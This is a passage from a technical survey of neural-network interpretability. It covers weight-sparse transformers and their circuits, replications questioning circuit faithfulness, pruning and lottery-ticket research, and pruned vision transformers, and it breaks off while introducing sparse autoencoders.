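Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it must choose a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it must tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines what can follow the variable's name.

For each task, the researchers search for the smallest circuit that still works. A circuit consists of nodes and the nonzero weights between them, called edges. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one point where a block reads or writes a single channel of the residual stream. The simplest MLP circuit, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another, has three nodes and two edges.

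The search gives every node a mask, a learned number that keeps the node if it is positive and otherwise freezes it at its average activation over the training data. The search minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the researchers use the slope of a smooth curve when they update the masks. They then adjust the number of nodes until the loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks, and lower is better.

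The search takes a lot of compute because tuning its settings requires 256 runs for each combination of model and task. It also measures circuit size in nodes, while the score is based on edges, so the circuit it finds may not have the fewest edges.

### Smaller circuits at the same loss

The main result is that the sparse model's circuits were 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. The gap was about the same for rough circuits as for very accurate ones.

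Performance on the task collapsed when the circuit was deleted and the rest of the network was left intact, so the circuits contain parts that the model needs. This is more informative than the finding that the circuits can do the task on their own, because the search selects circuits for that ability.

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making the model larger while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. If a network with a million nonzero weights grows from 1,000 neurons to 10,000, the number of connections per neuron falls from 1,000 to 100, and training can choose the million from more possible connections. Gao and colleagues tested models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and up to 1.9 billion weights in total.

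Longer training helped less. It lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so part of the gain from more data seems to come with less tidy circuits.

Limiting the weights also concentrated activity in the residual stream more than the activation rule directly requires, so imposed structure produced emergent structure. Enforcing some activation sparsity helped further, but too much worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size.

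### The quote circuit

The best-understood circuit, which closes strings, has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, in which each position in the text has a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current position's query with the keys at earlier positions and copies values mainly from the best matches.

First, two neurons in the earliest MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark and write to two channels of the residual stream. One channel is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

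A later attention head uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. There, the sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts. The explanation can mostly ignore the query because it is nearly constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at one value on all the training data, the resulting increase in loss was about 18% of the increase from removing the query altogether, so treating it as constant is a good approximation.

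Few explanations of a language model's behaviour are this complete. But the circuit's four main components have 41 edges, and the explanation covers only the 9 that take part in closing strings. One of the circuit's nodes kept its meaning across all the training data, with positive values inside double-quoted strings, negative values inside single-quoted ones and values near zero elsewhere. The researchers picked it as a good example and report that others have less consistent meanings.

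### The bracket counter

The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Some channels detect opening brackets. An attention head then averages their output over all the text so far by attending equally to every position, and the model uses this average to measure nesting depth. A second head turns this into a yes-or-no answer by responding only when the average exceeds a threshold.

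Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 10 word fragments give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a flat list with one opening bracket among 10 fragments. The circuit therefore implies that the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat, and Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model does. They also got it to misclassify a flat list as nested by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment above the list.

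These predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's small size. A small circuit might be an artefact of the search, but such a circuit would be unlikely to predict a surprising mistake that the whole model makes.

The diagram simplifies this circuit to 7 nodes and 4 edges. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the diagram have another 1,217. The researchers also removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They acknowledge that rescaling can hide superposition, but their extra checks suggest that it probably didn't here.

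A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and another later uses the name to find that place. This circuit was only partly interpretable. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to analyze. Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple, so the other 17 tasks are probably harder to explain.

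### Small circuits can mislead

The most serious challenge comes from an independent replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), which trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three language tasks. On two of the tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense models. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less pronounced.

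Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence opening with a male name and "when" after one opening with a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The nonsense circuit's larger size is reassuring, but the model had no reason to learn the task. The search can evidently assemble a mechanism from parts that serve other purposes.

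The circuits for real tasks also had problems. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended to every word equally, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value nodes were nearly inactive for everything except names. Pruning also changed the meaning of other nodes, including one that was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned model. The reverse test that Gao and colleagues used might not catch such errors, because a node can matter in the full model while doing something different in the circuit.

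The clearest failure was in generalisation. The task was to complete sentences about two people with "him" or "her", referring to the first. All the sentences in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second person. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on that shortcut. But many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss got almost all the same-gender sentences wrong.

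Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. One possible cause is that pruning weakens the total signal and the final normalisation step scales it back up, so a few nodes that push slightly towards the right answer can look decisive. Preventing this made the circuits much larger, and it improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another. A reply to the post suggests another explanation: the search may choose deletions whose errors happen to cancel. It proposes deleting random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the unused nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of deletions.

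The criticism applies only partly to the original study. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". The evidence for the quote and bracket circuits also goes beyond their low node counts, since researchers inspected both by hand and used the bracket circuit to make successful predictions. The 16-fold figure lacks this support because it depends on automatic searches across all 20 tasks. A search that found more faithful circuits might preserve the gap between sparse and dense models or change it a great deal.

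The original paper acknowledges part of this problem. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces each unused node's activation with values it takes on other inputs, instead of a single average. It also swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. The circuits don't fully pass, and the replacement step alone was much harder to pass than the test with averages.

There are also reasonable measures of how understandable a circuit is besides its size. If a node carries information in its strength as well as in whether it is on, an explanation has to cover both. Gao and colleagues tested this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally handled this restriction better. By this measure, reducing the number of nonzero weights made the models harder to explain, even though it made their circuits smaller.

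### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study one nonzero weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They remove the weight and see where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

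To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and separately only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 2, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 9, the remaining text accounts for 10%. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, the remaining text accounts for at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The last column of the table counts only weights whose rules passed reliably on ten fresh samples of text.

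| Model | Share of weights that are nonzero | Rules that passed on the original text | Rules that held up on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | about 1% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | about 2% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | nearly all | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | nearly all | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The most useful comparison is between Drori's two models, because they share an architecture and training data. The share of explainable weights was more than six times as high in the sparse model as in the other, and measuring it did not require choosing a task first. This supports the claim that weight-sparse training itself makes networks more readable, regardless of any flaws in the search for circuits.

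Single weights in dense models usually have tiny effects, which are hard to describe reliably. This could explain some of the gap, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report the same ordering among weights with effects of similar size. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the percentages by up to about 30 points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express, because nearly all of the rules used only two or three neighbouring word fragments. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. In one neuron that responds to numbers, each of the nine incoming weights had its own rule, and the rules separated one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Someone who looked only at the neuron's activations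 would have called it a number detector and missed these distinctions.

### The cost of sparse training

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Having fewer nonzero weights saves little, because training still computes gradients and stores optimiser state for every weight that might become nonzero again.

Sparse networks also train slowly on current hardware. Graphics chips multiply matrices quickly by moving numbers in blocks, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply these blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks would be at a disadvantage because it would need extra wiring to route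 each weight separately. They conclude that nobody will train a frontier model with so few connections.

They hope instead to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and use these simpler models to learn what to look for in larger ones. But they had not found a way to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both this limit and the cost as unsolved. The obstacle may not be purely technical, since more capable models might do complex things in ways that have no short description.

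Making only part of a finished model sparse takes less compute. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models to use as few attention links between positions as possible. Their method increases the penalty on links while the loss is below a chosen limit and relaxes it when the loss goes above. After fine-tuning, OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44% of its links, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges.

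This method limits how much worse the model may get and lets training decide where the remaining links go, so it specifies less than a fixed quota does. In GPT-2, each position kept far fewer than one link per head on average. A rule that keeps the top k links at every position can't go below one. But the weights remain dense, so the method simplifies how information moves between positions but not what happens to it inside each block. Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the original attention was redundant. That may be right, but fine-tuning could also have shifted some of what attention did to other parts of the model.

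Arora, Wu and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds sparse neuron circuits in ordinary models, so there may be less need to accept the drawbacks of sparse training.

### Bridges to existing models

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model with the same number of layers and linked the two with "bridges" that translate activations before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse.

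Three terms added to the usual loss keep the two models aligned. The first penalises inaccurate translations between their activations. The other two apply to hybrid runs, in which one model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the activations, and the other model runs the remaining layers. These terms penalise hybrid predictions that differ from the dense model's. Training covers only hybrids that switch models once, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every added layer.

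The researchers tested this on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records the type of an opening quotation mark, and changed its value from double to single. They translated the change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, whose probability of predicting a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second edit, meant to make the dense model treat a line starting with "return" as if it started with "while", raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

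This is a promising start, but the evidence consists of two edits to a very small model, using nodes the researchers picked by hand. An edit can also produce the right answer without acting on the mechanism the dense model normally uses. For example, the decoder might have learned a direction in the activations that promotes single quotation marks, even if the model usually stores the quote type in some other way.

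### The same algorithm or a different one?

Researchers can learn about ordinary models from sparse ones if sparse training finds the same algorithms as dense training and just lays them out more clearly. If it finds different algorithms, the circuits are still correct descriptions of the sparse models, but researchers may learn little from them about the models people use.

The original paper offers some evidence that sparse and dense models use similar algorithms. The same word fragments are hard for both to predict, with a correlation of 0.93 between their losses, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence about mechanisms, because the end of a common phrase is easy for any model to predict and a new variable name is hard.

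The bracket counter's mistake is more informative. Gao and colleagues found that similarly capable dense models also fail on long lists, as they would if they took an average too. But a small model could struggle with long lists for many reasons, including having seen few of them in training. A more specific test is to add ordinary text before a nested list, which should cause the same mistake as lengthening the list if the model is averaging. If dense models made that mistake at a similar ratio of brackets to text, it would be much harder to explain another way.

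Comparing the circuits directly has proved difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They listed the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The lists had about eight heads in common on average, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because many heads had tied scores, and the software listed lower-numbered heads first in both models. When the researchers broke ties at random, the average overlap fell to about half a head.

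They also grouped connections by layer, by the type of component they join and by their role in simpler proofs, and compared the groups. The overlap was 0.163 on a scale where 1 means identical lists, close to the 0.155 for a random baseline. The overlap did exceed the baseline at other levels of sparsity.

These results undermine one kind of evidence that dense and sparse models share an algorithm, but they aren't good evidence that the algorithms differ. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so two networks could run the same algorithm on different heads and score close to zero. In one example that Sheng and Fu traced in detail, the dense and sparse models followed the same broad path from input to answer through different components. Their sparse model also kept 1 weight in 4, a far milder constraint than 1 in 1,000.

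*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limited activations instead of weights, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to fire at a time. Short descriptions predicted with 87% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, compared with 61% in a dense model with the same loss. The researchers then trained a dense block to imitate one of the sparse blocks, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse block's neurons. This suggests that a dense layer can approximate an interpretable computation in a form that is hard to interpret. But this dense block was copying a sparse one, and a dense model trained on text from the start might never have learned such an interpretable computation.

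Researchers could test this by lifting the limit on connections late in training and continuing to train the sparse model as a dense one. If the quote circuit survived while the loss fell, the sparse solution would at least be one that ordinary training can preserve. If the circuit disappeared, the constraint was probably maintaining an arrangement that ordinary training would not keep. Besides the usual dense control, the experiment would need to compare dense models trained from different random starts, because two ordinary models may not use the same circuit either.

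## Does pruning uncover structure or destroy it?

Pruning a trained dense network takes far less compute than producing a sparse one with the training method of Gao and colleagues. If the trained network consists of a small working core plus weights that contribute little, pruning uncovers the core. But if the network's computation is spread over most of its weights, pruning destroys part of that computation, and retraining has to rebuild it.

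### Choosing what to remove

Magnitude pruning, the standard method, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. This makes sense if a neuron's inputs are about the same size, because a small weight adds little to the sum. But in large language models, the inputs differ enormously in size. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that in models above about 6 billion parameters, a few activations are roughly 100 times larger than the rest, and that zeroing these large activations badly damages the predictions.

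Their method, Wanda, takes the inputs into account:

score = |weight| × ‖input‖

The second factor is the input's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a small sample of text. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on an input with a norm of 1, and a weight of 0.1 on an input with a norm of 10. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight. Wanda gives the 0.5 weight a score of 0.5 and the 0.1 weight a score of 1.0, so it removes the 0.5 weight instead.

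The pruning method Wanda compares each weight only with the others leading into the same neuron, and removes the same fraction from every neuron. In language models, this worked better than ranking weights across a whole layer, although nothing about language requires equal fractions. It did not have the same advantage in image classifiers.

Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from LLaMA models without retraining. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 60.0% on seven tasks before pruning, 54.2% after Wanda and 46.9% after magnitude pruning. The largest, with 65 billion, fell from 67.0% to 66.7% with Wanda and to 62.7% with magnitude pruning. Because Wanda doesn't change the remaining weights, the researchers conclude that large language models contain sparse networks that already work.

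This is good evidence for the uncovering view, at least for large models and moderate pruning. But the network that pruning uncovers still has more than 30 billion weights. The choice of which half to remove also matters a lot. Some Nvidia chips can run a sparse network faster if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. When the researchers imposed that pattern, the largest model's average fell to 62.8%, although it kept the same number of weights.

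Later work builds on these methods. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradient information to the score, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) combines removing whole units with distillation, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the original. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) still describes plain magnitude pruning as working poorly on large models.

### Lottery tickets

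Training a pruned network from scratch would avoid training the dense one first, but earlier attempts had usually given lower accuracy. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suspected that the weights' starting values were the problem.

They gave a network random weights, saved a copy, trained the network and removed the smallest 20% of the weights. Then they reset the remaining weights to their saved values and repeated the process, each time removing 20% of the weights that were left. Three rounds leave 51% of the weights, seven leave 21%, and fifteen leave about 3.5%. The record of which weights remain is called the mask.

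The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match its accuracy when trained alone from the same starting values, in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin called this subnetwork a winning ticket. In a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets matched the full network's accuracy with as few as 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600. In three small convolutional networks, tickets were more accurate than the full networks as long as more than 2% of the weights remained.

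As a control, the researchers kept the same connections but drew new random starting values. In the digit network, accuracy fell below the original network's when 21% of the weights were left, whereas the real tickets matched the original until only 2.9% were left, so the pattern of connections alone did not explain the tickets' accuracy. The tickets' weights also hadn't simply started close to their final values, because they moved further during training than the other weights did.

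Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, and that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. If they are right, dense training is a search for such a subnetwork, and pruning uncovers the one it found.

### Rewinding to early training

The original recipe failed in larger networks. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, deeper image classifiers produced winning tickets only if the learning rate was lower or rose gradually at the start of training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) then tested the recipe on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The full network reached 76.1% accuracy. A pruned network reset to its starting values reached 73.7%, hardly better than the same connections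 with new random values (73.4%) or randomly chosen connections (73.1%).

Rewinding the surviving weights to their values from slightly later in training fixed this. The pruned ResNet-50 matched the full network when rewound to a point 5.5% of the way through training. For Inception-v3, another image classifier, 3.5% was enough.

Frankle and colleagues connect this to when in training a network settles on a solution. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting point, showing them the examples in different random orders, and then blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If every blend performs well, the copies have reached the same region of possible solutions. At the sparsest levels they studied, pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they passed this test. Pruned versions of the larger networks passed only if the copies started from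 weights that had already had some training.

In large networks, the useful subnetwork doesn't seem to be present in the random starting values. A short period of dense training helps create it, so imposing sparsity from the first step could keep it from forming. But rewinding doesn't show that anyone could find the subnetwork after so little training, because the mask still comes from a fully trained network.

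Whether successful pruning is evidence of a hidden core also depends on how much was pruned. VGG-16, a large classifier for small photographs, performed as well as the full network when connections were removed at random, until only 16.8% remained. Between 16.8% and 1.2%, pruning worked only when the choice of which connections to keep came from a trained network, and below 1.2% no method worked. For the much smaller ResNet-20, the same limits were 80% and 13.4%. Removing 80% of VGG-16's weights without harm therefore isn't evidence of a hidden core, since almost any 20% of the weights would work as well.

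### How much structure a mask holds

A mask specifies how many weights to keep in each layer and which ones. Shuffling the mask within each layer tests whether it matters which ones are kept. If a layer has 100 weights and the mask keeps 20, the shuffled mask still keeps 20, but in random positions. If accuracy stays the same, only the number of weights kept in each layer mattered.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, ran this check on four methods that prune before training. Shuffling never hurt accuracy and sometimes improved it, and new random starting weights made no difference. One method, GraSP, did just as well when the researchers kept the weights it rated worst. Each method is based on a different theory of which connections matter, but the only useful information in its masks was how heavily to prune each layer. Singh and Liu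 (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling the masks or drawing new starting weights barely alters the distribution of the surviving weights.

By contrast, shuffling the masks produced by magnitude pruning after training did lower accuracy, so it matters which individual connections those masks keep. The methods designed for use before training also became more sensitive to shuffling when the researchers applied them later, at least where their accuracy improved too. Information about individual connections seems to build up during training.

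The right pruning mask apparently works long before it can be identified from the network's current weights. In ResNet-20, a mask taken from the finished network worked well when applied to the weights from step 1,000. Magnitude pruning based only on the current weights didn't reach the same accuracy until step 25,000.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, extended the check to lottery tickets whose weights were reset to their starting values. Accuracy did not fall when they rearranged the connections within each layer, or when they chose the mask using scrambled images and random labels but then trained on real data. With 90% of ResNet32's weights removed, the tickets reached 92.6% accuracy. Networks with randomly picked connections, and a simple rule for how many to keep in each layer, reached 93.0%. The full network reached 94.6%.

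Different training recipes may explain why this result appears to contradict the original lottery ticket result. Su and colleagues used a high learning rate, at which Frankle and Carbin had also failed to find winning tickets in a similar network. When Su and colleagues retrained from the surviving weights' trained values instead of resetting them, accuracy rose to 94.1%. Shuffling those values among the surviving connections lowered it to 92.4%, about the same as for a ticket reset to its initial weights. In that setting, most of what pruning preserved was in the trained weights rather than the pattern of connections.

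Two newer studies suggest that masks can hold more structure than these failures imply. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a search for masks at or near the start of training. In ResNet-20, the masks it found clearly beat their shuffled and reversed versions. The earlier methods may therefore have failed because they chose connections poorly, not because there were no good choices.

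Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, studied why a mask from one network fails in another with different starting weights. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 3 in one network may do what neuron 40 does in another. They trained a second dense network, paired neurons that had similar activations in the two networks, and reordered the mask to match. The second network did better with the reordered mask than with the original, especially at higher sparsity. This suggests that separate training runs arrive at partly similar arrangements of connections. But the method needs two trained dense networks, and even the reordered mask did poorly unless the weights were rewound to a point after the start of training, rather than to their initial values. Adnan and colleagues also cite evidence that an ordinary lottery ticket largely relearns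 the solution it came from, so its success isn't an independent rediscovery of that solution.

### Wider networks use more weights

If a task needs only a certain number of weights, the extra weights in a wider network should be surplus. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* with networks of different widths. After training, they removed the smallest weights in each layer, 2% at a time and without retraining, until accuracy had fallen by 5%. They call the fraction of weights remaining the effective density.

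| Width of the digit-reading network | Total weights | Share that had to stay | Expected share if the core stayed the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times the default | 23,920 | 70.6% | 100% |
| 0.5 times | 125,600 | 50.7% | 91.0% |
| Default | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| 2 times | 592,400 | 39.0% | 19.5% |
| 5 times | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 6.0% |

The core's share of the weights falls with width, but far more slowly than it would if the core stayed the same size. The core grows from about 115,000 weights at the default width to about 622,000 in the widest network. In ResNets, the share was between 53% and 55% at every width. A wide network could represent any of the narrow network's solutions by leaving the rest of its weights at zero, but training didn't produce one of those solutions. inneratom-ai's counts of neurons in language models showed a similar pattern.

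The default network here has the same architecture as Frankle and Carbin's digit network. Without retraining, the default network needed 43.3% of its weights to stay within the permitted drop in accuracy. With repeated retraining, Frankle and Carbin's network needed only 3.6% to match its original accuracy. The optimisers and stopping rules differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. Ordinary training finds a solution that uses many more weights than the task needs. Heavy pruning with retraining must therefore do more than remove unused parts, and it probably moves the function into fewer weights.

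Schoots and colleagues considered three explanations for the growing core and didn't settle on one. One is that wider networks might compute different functions, and the digit networks showed some sign of this, but the convolutional ones didn't. Another is that wider networks might use the extra width to keep different jobs apart, which would make their neurons less polysemantic, but the evidence was indirect and mixed.

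The remaining possibility is that weights that start small tend to stay small, so a fixed share is always removable. One test compared the smallest 40% of weights before and after training. The overlap was about 59% in the convolutional layers of one network, against a stated chance level of 16%. The 59% can't be a share of all the weights, because each set contains only 40% of them. If it's a share of the small weights, the chance level should be 40%. The convolutional layers exceed both levels, so the starting values may matter there. The overlap in the first two layers of the wider digit networks is below both levels.

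The experiments used small networks. Schoots and colleagues also point out that magnitude pruning is unlikely to find the smallest working subnetwork. Effective density is therefore a better measure of how widely a trained solution is spread across the network than of how much of the network the task requires.

### Pruned vision transformers are not simpler

A pruned network that works well may be no easier to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this by using the pruning method Wanda to remove 70% or 90% of the weights in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. The fine-tuning that normally follows pruning can itself change how neurons behave, so Zhang included a control network that was fine-tuned the same way but not pruned.

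The study compares the models at five levels. Modularity measures how much more cleanly the weights divide into groups than in a shuffled copy. Discriminability measures how well a neuron or sparse autoencoder feature separates one class from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Label entropy is 0 for a neuron that responds to one class and 6.91 for one that responds equally to all 1,000. The last two rows are about attribution maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly drive a decision.

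| Measure | Simpler or better if | Dense | Fine-tuned only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | – | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Weights: modularity | higher | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons: discriminability | higher | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Neurons: label entropy | lower | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| Autoencoder features: discriminability | higher | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
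| Circuits: share of all nodes | lower | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuits: shared core relative to size | lower | 0.177 | – | 0.184 | 0.197 |
| Maps: effect of deleting marked rather than random pixels | higher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Maps: score for adding marked pixels, adjusted for confidence | higher | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.766 | 0.577 |

Only the weights became simpler, and much of that improvement came directly from the deletions. When Zhang measured the 70% model's modularity against shuffled copies that kept its zeros in place, it fell from 0.54 to 0.33, not far above the dense model's 0.27.

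Removing 70% of the weights and then fine-tuning made the neurons worse at separating classes, but fine-tuning alone did slightly more damage, so the decline can't be attributed to pruning. In a second transformer, DeiT-B, the pruned model's neurons were slightly worse than those of the control, which was only fine-tuned. The autoencoder features responded to slightly fewer classes than before, but they also separated classes less well.

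Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's own decisions about a class, for each of 100 classes. The search limits how far normalisation can amplify the remaining signal, a problem Drori had suspected in the search for weight-sparse circuits, and compares circuits that reproduce their models equally well. The pruned models' circuits were slightly larger than the dense model's. Fine-tuning alone added 0.24 percentage points to circuit size, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. A few alternative settings removed the difference, but none made the pruned models' circuits clearly smaller.

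The pruned circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense ones. But they held 24.2% and 24.9% of the surviving weights, compared with 22.8% in the dense model, so they were smaller only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Gao and colleagues also scored circuits by their connections, and some of the 16-fold difference they found could have the same cause. Having fewer connections to trace is still useful, but it doesn't mean that fewer parts of the network contribute to a decision.

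Pruning also made the models fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the nodes with their average activations, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% models kept about half, and the 90% models kept almost none. This may explain the attribution results, since a fragile model loses confidence whichever pixels are removed. The fragility could also inflate the circuit sizes of the most heavily pruned models, because the circuit search replaces nodes in the same way. With a different replacement method, the 90% model's circuits were no longer clearly larger than the dense model's, but the 70% model's still were.

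Zhang suggests that training with few weights can organise a computation around sparsity, while pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. This explanation fits the contrast with Gao and colleagues' models, but those also differed in being language models with far fewer nonzero weights. The obvious test is to train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

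### Uneven losses

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large loss in some classes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 at each of several levels of pruning and compared them class by class. Removing 70% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.0%, but in 372 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy shifted by significantly more or less than the average. At 90% pruning, average accuracy was 72.6% and 637 classes showed such a shift. The test would flag about 50 classes by chance, so the 68 it found at 30% pruning could be mostly chance, but the counts at 70% and 90% are far too high for that. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

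Hooker and colleagues then collected the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the test images. They were hard even for unpruned networks, which got only 40% of a sample right. People who inspected such images said that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. They also judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning therefore partly changes how networks handle bad data, which may be no loss. The changes on fine distinctions are more worrying, because few examples support that knowledge and losing it barely affects average accuracy.

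Wanda's scoring method suggests one way this could happen. Suppose Wanda scores connections using 1,000 images, one per class. One input to a neuron is 10 for the only alligator image and 0 for the rest, while another is 1 for every image. Their norms are 10 and about 32. If the weights are equal, Wanda removes the alligator connection first because its input has the smaller norm, even though that connection may be essential for recognising alligators.

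Pruning 70% of DeiT-III's weights with Wanda, without fine-tuning, damaged the American alligator class most in Zhang's tests, cutting its accuracy from 92% to 48%. Zhang then restored only the deleted weights that connected nodes in the dense model's alligator circuit, and accuracy returned to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring weights this way reversed 93% of the total fall in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits, or among random nodes, reversed at most 42%.

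The dense network therefore had its own structure for each class, and pruning damaged it by removing weights that looked unimportant individually. Fine-tuning can repair some of this damage, but unevenly. With 90% of the weights gone, the fine-tuned model was still 20 percentage points less accurate per class than the unpruned control. Classes with larger circuits in the dense model tended to lose more accuracy, but the correlation was only about 0.4, so circuit size is a weak predictor of which classes will lose the most. The averages for pruned LLaMA models don't show which of their rarer skills survived.

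## Does a sparse dictionary reveal a network's structure or add its own?

Unlike pruning, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't change the network. It constrains only the description of the network, which it builds from a few entries in a learned dictionary. That constraint may still add structure to the description that the network doesn't have.

### How an SAE describes an activation

An SAE works on the activations of one layer at one position in the text, which form a list of numbers, x. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a bias for each dictionary entry and applies ReLU or a similar function. This gives each entry i a coefficient fᵢ, which is zero for most entries. Each entry also has a direction dᵢ, which is a list of numbers as long as x. The decoder multiplies the directions by their coefficients and adds them up, along with a constant b:

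x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

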